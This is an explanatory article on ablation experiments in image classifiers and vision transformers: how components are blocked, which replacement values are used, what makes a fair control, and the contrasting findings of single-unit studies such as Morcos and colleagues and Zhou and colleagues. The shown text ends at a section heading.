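# Disentangling causal mechanisms in image classifiers by blocking parts of the model

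## What does it mean to block part of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "ski resort". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. Training adjusts the weights to favour correct labels but doesn't specify how the network should arrive at them. To investigate how a trained network does this, an experimenter can block one part of it, which means replacing that part's output with a value that carries no information about the current image, and measure how the network's decisions change. Much of the literature calls this ablation.

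Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's dependence on where a picture was taken. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial classifier on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, its most specific animal label was "mammal". The paper also describes a network trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. This network mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of pictures from sites absent from the training data. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The errors therefore depended on something that changed with the site, and the scenery around the animal was probably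 only part of it. These tests change only the input, so they do not reveal which parts of the network are responsible.

The idea of studying how a system works by damaging part of it comes from brain research. In the early nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and recorded what the animals could no longer do. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word "ablation" for engineered systems in the 1970s, and Richard Meyes and colleagues applied the method to trained image networks in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019).

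Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for something different. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such studies change the design before training, to justify a new module. A network trained without a module can learn to do the module's job another way, so the result is evidence about the design rather than about what a finished network does with the module. Pruning, which deletes weights to shrink a network and reduce the computation it needs, uses operations closer to blocking but has a different purpose.

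### One image through a convolutional network

A convolutional network classifies an image by combining small local patterns. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a family of these networks, usually called VGG, that several blocking experiments have since used.

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. The first layer slides 64 filters over this grid. At every position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a square of 3 by 3 pixels, and the layer sets negative results to zero. A filter's results over all positions form a map of where the pattern it detects occurs. This map is called a channel, and each whole channel counts as one unit.

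Each later layer does the same to the channels of the layer before it, starting with the 64 channels of the first. At five points, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 square, which halves the width and height of the maps. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512 through the network. The 16-layer version has thirteen convolutional layers, the last of which produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions. After the last pooling step, three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn these maps into 1,000 scores, one for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

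An experimenter can block the model at any of these points. To block a unit, they set one of the 512 final maps to zero at every position. To block a connection, they set to zero only the weights that link one channel to another in the next layer, so the first channel can still influence everything else. Blocking a whole layer is also possible but not very informative here, because VGG is a plain chain and the later layers would receive no information about the image.

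### One image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped the sliding filters in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the network adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch, and the classifier computes the label from its final state.

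Twelve layers follow, each with two stages. In the first, twelve attention heads work side by side. For every vector in the sequence, a head computes a set of weights over all the vectors and mixes their contents in those proportions, which is how information travels from one place in the image to another. In the second stage a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each vector separately. Both stages add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

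$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z'_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running sum $z$ the residual stream. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to write CLIP's final class token as its starting value plus one term for each head and one for each MLP. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and its image encoder can be a vision transformer. The Base model has 144 head terms and 12 MLP terms, and each head term splits further into contributions from individual patches.

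Researchers can therefore block heads, MLPs, whole layers, or what a head takes from a given patch. Blocking a whole layer makes more sense here than in VGG, because the running sum carries information past it. A head affects the result directly, through the term it adds to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers receive and hence what they add. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, separates these direct and indirect effects. Gandelsman and colleagues' sum covers only the direct effect. Zeroing a head while the network runs removes both, so two experiments that "remove the same head" can give different numbers.

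### Causal factors and components

Take a classifier whose training photographs show cows mostly on grass. Two different things in this story go by the name of mechanism.

One causal mechanism is the process that produced the picture. In a picture of a cow, the causal factors include the cow's shape, the colour of its coat and the ground it stands on. Someone could vary each of these separately, for instance by moving the cow to a beach. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) describes work that treats such factors as having no causes of their own in the model of how images arise. They are still correlated in real photographs, since farmers keep cows on pasture. A cue is a causal factor as it appears in the image, such as a stretch of green texture, and a classifier may or may not use it.

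The other mechanism is the computation that turns pixels into a label. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) borrow a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In a network, the parts are the units, heads, layers and connections listed above.

Blocking experiments act on components in order to learn about causal factors. There is no switch marked "grass" inside a network. There are numbered units, and an experimenter can turn one off and check whether the presence of grass still affects the cow score. That a certain unit carries a certain cue is a hypothesis, and it may well be wrong. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, individual neurons often encode information about several concepts at once, and networks tend to spread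 information over many neurons. (Some researchers respond by erasing a concept from a layer's activations instead of blocking any component.)

### Intervention and the average causal effect

A unit can be active whenever a picture contains grass and still have no influence on the label, if the later layers give its output no weight. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether the match between a unit and trees is a spurious correlation or whether the unit has a causal role. More observations of when the unit is active cannot answer this question.

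An intervention can show whether part of a network affects its output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interventions formally. It treats every quantity in the network as a variable, with a rule that computes it from other variables. A hard intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves all the other rules alone. If the cow score then changes for the same image, the replacement caused the change, because nothing else differed. The choice of constant, such as zero or an average, matters a good deal.

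Neural networks are unusually well suited to blocking experiments. *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that brain lesions often have unclear boundaries and that data from before the injury are often missing. With a network, the experimenter can run the same photograph through the intact and blocked versions and read every intermediate value both times. The drawback, according to *The Hydra Effect*, is that the parameters have no obvious meaning, even though we know the causal model exactly, down to each one.

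One image proves little, so experimenters average. For a component $C$, a class $y$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, write $s_y(x_i)$ for the class score with the network intact and $s_y^{-C}(x_i)$ for the score with $C$ blocked. The average causal effect of blocking $C$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}(C, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_y(x_i) - s_y^{-C}(x_i)\right].$$

A positive value means the component was raising the score. The definition adapts one from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied networks that generate images. *GAN Dissection* compared how much of an object, such as a tree, appeared with certain units forced on and with the same units forced off. A classifier doesn't generate images, so the definition here uses the class score instead of the amount of the object, and the intact network instead of the one with units forced on.

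Suppose an experimenter suspects that unit A carries the grass cue and picks unit B from the same layer for comparison. The cow scores below are invented.

| Image | Intact | A blocked | Effect of A | B blocked | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Empty pasture | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Cow on beach | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Empty beach | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

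The average causal effect of A on the cow score is (3.0 + 2.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 1.5, and that of B is 0.2, so A matters more. Splitting the images by content shows why: A's effect depends on whether there is grass in the picture, and hardly at all on whether there is a cow. The effect averages 2.9 with grass and 0.1 without it, compared with 1.55 with a cow and 1.45 without one.

The average depends on which images are used. On beach scenes alone, A would look useless. The table also shows that the cow on the pasture still scores 6.0 with A blocked. If no other class scores higher, the label stays "cow", and measuring accuracy would not detect the effect of blocking A.

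### Necessary and sufficient

A component, or a set of components, is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is blocked. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents ablation as a test of necessity. This is right for the usual experiment, which blocks one part and keeps the rest, but blocking everything except that part tests sufficiency.

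Bau and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, by blocking a few units and then by blocking all but a few. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%. The intact network reached 81.4%. The four units that reduced accuracy most when blocked individually responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Blocking all four together reduced accuracy to 64.0%, and blocking the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the network as a whole still worked. When they instead kept those 20 units and blocked the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

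For this one class, then, the 20 units were nearly necessary and nearly sufficient. They were nearly sufficient only with the twelve convolutional layers below them left intact to supply their input.

A unit can be necessary or sufficient for an effect without being both. If two units carry the same information about grass, and the layers above can use either one, each is sufficient for the grass cue to have its effect, but neither is necessary. If the label "ski resort" required both snow and mountains, a snow unit would be necessary for the label but not sufficient.

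### A recipe in four steps

Put together, an experiment that uses components to learn about causal factors goes like this:

1. State in advance which component is thought to carry which cue ("unit A carries grass").
2. Block that component in the trained network and leave everything else as it was.
3. Measure the change in the class score on images with the cue and on images without it.
4. Block something else of the same kind and size, and compare.

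Experimenters often skip the third step. The ski-resort experiment shows that certain units matter for a class. One of them is called a "snow" unit because its active regions overlap with snow in pictures, but this is again a correlation. Testing the label would require comparing ski resorts with and without snow.

Hütten and colleagues show why the first and last steps are useful. They studied networks that locate and label objects, including DETR, a transformer with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that produces the detections. Based on earlier results, they predicted that DETR's performance would fall most when they damaged the decoder's attention and least when they damaged the encoder's. They then set randomly selected weights to zero in one type of component at a time, with 100 random draws at each level of damage. Zeroing half the targeted weights in the encoder's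 attention lowered their localisation measure by 39 percentage points and their classification measure by 29. Zeroing the same proportion in the decoder's self-attention, where its vectors exchange information with one another, barely affected localisation and slightly improved classification. They could tell that their prediction was wrong because they had written it down and had damaged the other components by the same amount.

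## How is a part blocked, and what makes the test fair?

When an experimenter blocks a component, the layers after it still need a value in place of its output. Papers use different replacement values, and the choice can make the same component look indispensable or useless.

### Replacement values

Write $h(x)$ for a component's output on image $x$, $f(x)$ for the intact network's prediction, and $f_a(x)$ for the prediction when the component's output is $a$ instead. There are five common replacements:

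| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Dataset mean | $\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(x_i)$ | How much does it matter that the output varies between images? |
| Resampled value | $h(x')$, where $x'$ is another image drawn at random | How much does it matter that the output comes from this image? |
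| Added noise | $h(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | How precise does the output have to be? |
| Optimal constant | $a^* = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_a(x_i), f(x_i))$ | How well could the rest of the network do without information from the component? |

In the last row, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as the blocked network's prediction moves away from the intact network's. The replacement in that row comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Li and Janson call a method "total" if the replacement does not depend on the current image. Adding noise is a partial method, because the noisy value still depends on the image.

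*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every image, zeroing it may ruin the predictions even though its output can't indicate whether there is grass in the picture. The deviation is therefore more relevant to questions about cues.

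Li and Janson also describe counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from a matched input that differs only in the information under study. For a room classifier, the matched input could be the same photograph with the bed edited out. This test closely targets one causal factor, but someone has to construct the pairs, and the method is again partial because the edited photograph shares most of its content with the original.

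### The bed channel

Suppose a network that recognises rooms has a "bed" channel. To keep things simple, treat its output as one number, which is 4 on the half of the images that contain a bed and 0 on the rest. The last layer adds 1.5 times this number to the "bedroom" score, so the channel is worth 6 points when there is a bed. Blocking it changes the bedroom score as follows:

| Replacement | Images with a bed | Images without a bed | Average causal effect |
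|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean (2) | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Resampled value | −6 or 0, with equal chance | +6 or 0, with equal chance | 0 in expectation |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 | random, standard deviation 3 | random, standard deviation 3 | 0 in expectation |

The last column shows the average causal effect (intact score minus blocked score, averaged over all images). When the channel's value is replaced with the mean or a resampled value, the losses on bed images cancel the gains on the others, so the channel appears to do nothing. Experimenters can avoid this by splitting the images by content or by averaging the absolute size of each change.

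The optimal constant depends on what else the network computes. Suppose there is only one other label, "living room", and the two labels score equally before the bed channel adds its points. The intact network then gives "bedroom" a probability of 99.8% on images with a bed and 50% on the rest. Once a constant replaces the channel, the probability is the same on every image. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, the blocked network minimizes it by outputting the average of the two values, 74.9%. A constant of about 0.73 produces this output.

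The loss rises by 0.21 nats (the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural) with the optimal constant, 0.34 with zero, 0.45 with the mean and 0.75 with resampled values. The mean increases the loss more than zero does here because, on images without a bed, it raises the probability of "bedroom" from 50% to 95%.

### States that never arose in training

The damage in the bed example has two sources, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component would have conveyed about the image, and spoofing occurs when the replacement value adds false information. For example, when the image shows an empty room, a resampled value of 4 falsely signals to the later layers that there is a bed.

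Spoofing can also put the network in a state that no training image produced. In a real network, a bed usually activates several channels together, perhaps for pillows, a headboard and the bed itself. If the experimenter sets the bed channel to its value from a beach photograph, the pillow and headboard channels stay active while the bed channel is off. Training adjusted the later weights only on combinations that occurred, so the network was never trained to respond sensibly to this one. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unfamiliar combination.

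Li and Janson prove that no total method gives a smaller rise in loss than the optimal constant. A total method's replacement doesn't depend on the image, so using one amounts to drawing constants from some distribution. The expected loss is the average of the losses from these constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the image, any additional rise in loss from another total method must be due to spoofing.

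This additional damage can account for most of the total. Li and Janson measured it in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences where the model must supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss increase under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the increase under zeroing, 33.0% of that under the mean and 17.7% of that under resampling. The ranking of components also depended on the method. The ranking under counterfactual replacement (other names in the same sentence) had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under the optimal constant, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

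The optimal constant has no formula, so the experimenter must search for it separately for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts at the mean, takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and stops early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves. The result is optimal only for the chosen data and loss. The definition also allows a value that the component never takes, and Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain.

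### Which replacement is mildest?

Setting blocked channels to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in an experiment by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), although many researchers choose the mean because it seems gentler. The experiment appears in an appendix to *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They took convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and blocked more and more channels, setting each either to zero or to its mean at every position of the map.

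They warn in general that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes is likely to hurt performance, which may explain the result. Their networks set negative values to zero in every layer except the output, so zero is an ordinary value for a channel and usually means its pattern is absent. But the mean, like the 2 in the bed example, may be a value the channel almost never takes.

In some vision transformers, zero is an unusual value, so zeroing a part can overstate how much the network depends on its content. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, which are extra tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no patch of the image. Zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points, but replacing them with their mean, with noise, or with registers from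 other images kept performance within about one point of the intact network's. These replacements did change the network's internal representations, so they were a meaningful test. In these tests, the network needed plausible values in the registers, but not the values from the current image.

Sometimes the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) blocked the five heads of a language model that mattered most for school mathematics problems, and performance fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means. Researchers can't know this in advance, so it is worth trying more than one replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did when it repeated its main zeroing experiments with means. Differences between the results are also informative. Parodi and colleagues learned what the registers do from such a difference.

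Researchers have also tried to detect unnatural states directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying language models that score text, measures how far a replacement $a$ lies from the component's usual outputs with the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those outputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance. For a single number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The library flags values above 2 by default. In the bed example, both the mean and the standard deviation are 2, so the mean has a distance of 0 and passes the check perfectly, although the channel never outputs it. The check also looks at one component at a time. A bed value from a beach photograph would pass too, because it is ordinary by itself and strange only next to active pillow and headboard channels.

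An unnatural state doesn't always spoil the experiment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states across a wide range of intervention methods, and distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. If the later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, it does no harm. If it sets off a computation that ordinary inputs would not, the experiment measures something the intact network doesn't do. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) supplies test cases in which the pernicious interventions are known, so that researchers can score methods for detecting them. (Masking pixels in the input raises a similar problem, since photographs don't normally contain grey squares.)

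### Where to make the cut

Even with a good replacement value, an experimenter can block the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example in existing research code for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small processes text, but it uses the same kind of attention blocks as a vision transformer and, like the Base model described earlier, has twelve layers of twelve heads.

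Each head in such a block produces 64 numbers per token. The block joins the twelve results into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix $W^O$, called the output projection. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the formula, which one can also write as a sum over heads:

$$\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \dots, \mathrm{head}_{12})\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \mathrm{head}_i\, W^O_i,$$

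where $W^O_i$ is the slice of the matrix that multiplies head $i$. Blocking head 3 with zeros means deleting the third term. The experimenter can do this by zeroing the head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

The code that Huang audited instead zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, when each number can contain contributions from all twelve heads. For example, if a block has two heads that output 5 and 2, and the projection returns their sum and difference, the result is 7 and 3. Correctly removing the first head gives 2 and −2. Zeroing the projection's first output gives 0 and 3, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

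Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads both ways. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller model (r = 0.001, again with no overlap). The mistake is hard to notice because the faulty version also produces a ranking with some large effects at the top. Automatic tests in Huang's code guard against it by confirming that the intervention changes only the intended slice and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

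### What to measure

In Huang's main task, copying, the model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It ranked the right word first in 99.5% of cases. The comparison task was adding numbers up to 20, which the model never got right. Accuracy is a poor measure on both tasks because it can't fall below 0%, and near 100% a component can lose much of its influence without changing which answer ranks first.

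The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer has neither problem. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 44%. The model was nearly always right but far from certain, so this probability could change a lot without affecting accuracy. Image classifiers need the same precaution, as in the example where the cow kept its label when the grass unit was blocked.

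### Comparison components and fresh images

Blocking almost any component may do some harm, so a drop in performance means little until one knows how large a drop to expect from blocking an arbitrary one. If an experimenter measures 144 heads and picks the five with the largest effects, some of those effects will be large partly by chance, and measuring them again on the same examples won't correct for this.

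Huang split 200 copying examples in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured the effect of blocking them on the other. Blocking one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, cutting its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads (p = 0.001).

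Random heads from the whole network may still be an unfair comparison. Four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, and damage to early layers can be more disruptive in general. Morcos and colleagues saw this in all three image networks they studied. Huang drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, and their average effect was 0.051 nats, still far below 0.412.

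A fair test also matches the size of the disturbance. Removing a component with a large output changes the running sum more, and any change of that size might do similar damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses control disturbances with the same size and position as the real one but no relation to what the blocked part computed.

### An unrelated task

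Blocking the chosen heads affects copying more than blocking random heads does, which shows that the chosen heads matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for everything else. Huang tested this by blocking the same heads during the addition task and subtracting the effect there from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones. Random sets reached 0.139 often enough (p = 0.078) that Huang called the result only suggestive. The evidence was weaker in a larger run with 500 examples per task, planned in advance as a single attempt, where the difference was 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

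About two-thirds of the original effect on copying also appeared in addition. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads were clearly more important for copying (p = 0.001), so specificity may vary between models. Huang's comparison task is also weak because the model could copy but couldn't add to begin with. A task that the model performs about as well as copying would make a better comparison.

The ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues included this kind of control. It also measured accuracy over all kinds of scene, which barely changed. This is much stronger evidence of specificity than Huang obtained for GPT-2 small.

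To test the bed channel rigorously, the experimenter would choose it using one set of room photographs, then block its whole map before it mixes with other channels. On a second set of photographs, they would measure the log-probability of "bedroom" and compare the result with that from blocking random channels in the same layer with similarly large outputs. They would also check that the blocked network can still recognise other rooms, such as kitchens.

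### Double dissociation

Comparing against an unrelated task can still mislead if that task is more robust to damage. Telling faces apart usually depends on smaller differences than telling a chair from a dog. If blocking some units severely impairs face recognition but not object recognition, the units may be specialised for faces, or face recognition may be the first to fail under any damage.

Neuropsychologists face the same ambiguity with brain injuries, and their remedy is to look for the reverse pattern as well. A double dissociation consists of two lesions: one harms the first task more than the second, and the other harms the second more than the first. The following accuracies are invented:

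| Network | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Units for faces blocked | 55% | 84% |
| Units for objects blocked | 83% | 50% |

The fragility of face recognition can't fully explain these results. It could explain the second row, but in the third row face recognition is the task that still works. For a fair comparison, both sets should contain the same number of units and come from the same layers.

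Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used face and object lesions to investigate why the human brain has regions specialised for faces. One possible reason is that separate systems are a good way to recognise both faces and objects. The researchers trained some networks only on faces and others only on objects, and each kind performed poorly on the other task. They also trained networks on both tasks at once, without reserving any units for faces, so training could have produced one shared system or two separate ones.

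Lesions can distinguish these outcomes. In a fully shared system, blocking the units that matter most for faces would also harm performance on objects. Dobs and colleagues found that the networks had instead developed separate systems for faces and objects. They also found varying degrees of separation for other visual categories. They suggest that the brain's specialisation has the same origin, but acknowledge that this is conjecture.

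The two tasks differ in both their pictures and their labels, so we can't tell from the lesions alone whether the units are specialised for a kind of image or a kind of decision. A double dissociation also doesn't require complete separation. In the table above, blocking the face units still lowers the object score by six points, which could happen if many units serve both tasks but contribute more to one than the other.

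The same design works for two cues within one task. An experimenter could measure how much the cow score depends on grass, by comparing pictures with and without it, and how much it depends on the animal's shape. If blocking one set of units mostly removed the effect of grass, and blocking another mostly removed the effect of shape, a difference in fragility could not explain both results. The network would then be processing the two cues at least partly in different units.

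## What does switching off single units show?

Many image classifiers contain units that are active mainly for one class of picture or one kind of object. These units are appealing for explaining a classifier because a person can name each one by looking at the pictures that activate it. In 2018, two groups of researchers blocked such units and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Morcos and colleagues found that the most class-specific units were no more important than the others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit could badly damage recognition of particular classes.

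### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit favours one class with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the unit's output over all test images of each class, which gives one number per class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these numbers and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

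The index is 0 for a unit with the same average output for every class, and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, and one of its units has an average output of 6 on cows and 1.5 on the other nine classes. Its selectivity is (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5) = 0.6. Another unit averages 4 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes. This unit separates animals from vehicles very well, but its selectivity for any one animal class is only (4 − 1.78) / (4 + 1.78) = 0.38, because four of the other nine classes also activate it.

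Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They repeated their experiments with mutual information and got similar results. Mutual information measures how much a unit's output reveals about the class, and it counts information about several classes. Both measures describe only a unit's activity, so the researchers still had to block units to find out which ones matter.

### Networks that memorise

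The experiments used three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A residual network is a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to their input, much as the layers of a vision transformer do.

Morcos and colleagues first measured how much a network depends on individual units in general. They set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy along the way. The resulting cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. They drew curves for ten random orders so that the result wouldn't depend on any single one.

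They then compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled ones. Shuffling removes any pattern that connects the pictures to their labels, so a network can only learn the shuffled labels by memorising them. For this reason, the researchers measured accuracy on the training images, where almost all the networks' answers matched the labels they had learned. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised. The researchers' explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs.

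The same was true of networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures withstood blocking better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to blocking had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

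To see whether more selective units matter more, the researchers blocked units one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss from blocking it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

Depth alone could produce a negative correlation like this, because selectivity increases with depth in these networks, while damage to early layers is more harmful. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

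Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network through them could be misleading. They also noted a limitation that turned out to be important. They had tested selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to units that respond to a feature.

### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on the class "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

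Both results can be true because the overall figure is an average. If every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\Delta_c,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the change for class $c$. The losses for "youth hostel" and "bedroom" add up to 38 points, which becomes about 0.1 points after dividing by 365. Even if a class went from perfect accuracy to zero, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points. An experimenter who looks only at the overall figure will therefore miss almost any unit that serves just a few classes.

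For more than half of the units in the bed unit's layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls caused the largest drop, 50 points for the class "waterfall".

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed the unit whose loss reduced that class's accuracy most. On average across classes, removing the first five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by over 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

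They found that switching off more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy more on whichever class suffered most. The two groups had measured different things, and switching off a specialised unit should be expected to have little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on one class.

A drop in overall accuracy can also hide gains for individual classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a small handwritten-digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Blocking one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7 points. Blocking another mainly harmed the recognition of ones, and overall accuracy fell by 11.6 points. With ten classes instead of 365, the loss of a specialised unit is much easier to see in overall accuracy.

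### How much could be due to selection?

The accuracy drop for the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 drops, so it can be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation images per class, so a few images can noticeably change a class's accuracy.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that blocking a unit changes whether the network is right on 10% of the pictures, that gains and losses are equally likely, and that no class is special. The change in each class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of

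$$\sqrt{0.10/200} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The largest loss among 365 classes would typically be about 2.9 standard deviations, or 6.5 points. If the experimenter also picks the most striking of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the largest loss would be about 10 points.

The bed unit's 23 and 15 points are well above this, so selection is very unlikely to explain them. But it could explain much of the smaller losses, including some just over 10 points. Selection also tends to exaggerate real effects, which is why Huang chose attention heads on one half of the examples and measured them on the other. If the search chose its units on the same images used to measure the damage, the 28 and 40 points may be exaggerated.

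As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units, and removed one axis at a time. Selecting the worst-affected of 365 classes inflates the measured loss for random axes too, but removing real units caused larger losses.

Chance also doesn't easily explain which classes were damaged. Removing the waterfall unit mostly harmed "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring", which all involve water. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict which class would be harmed most when a given unit was removed. On the units of two other networks, its predictions were right about 39% of the time. Guessing evenly among 365 classes would be right less than 1% of the time.

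### Units that match concepts

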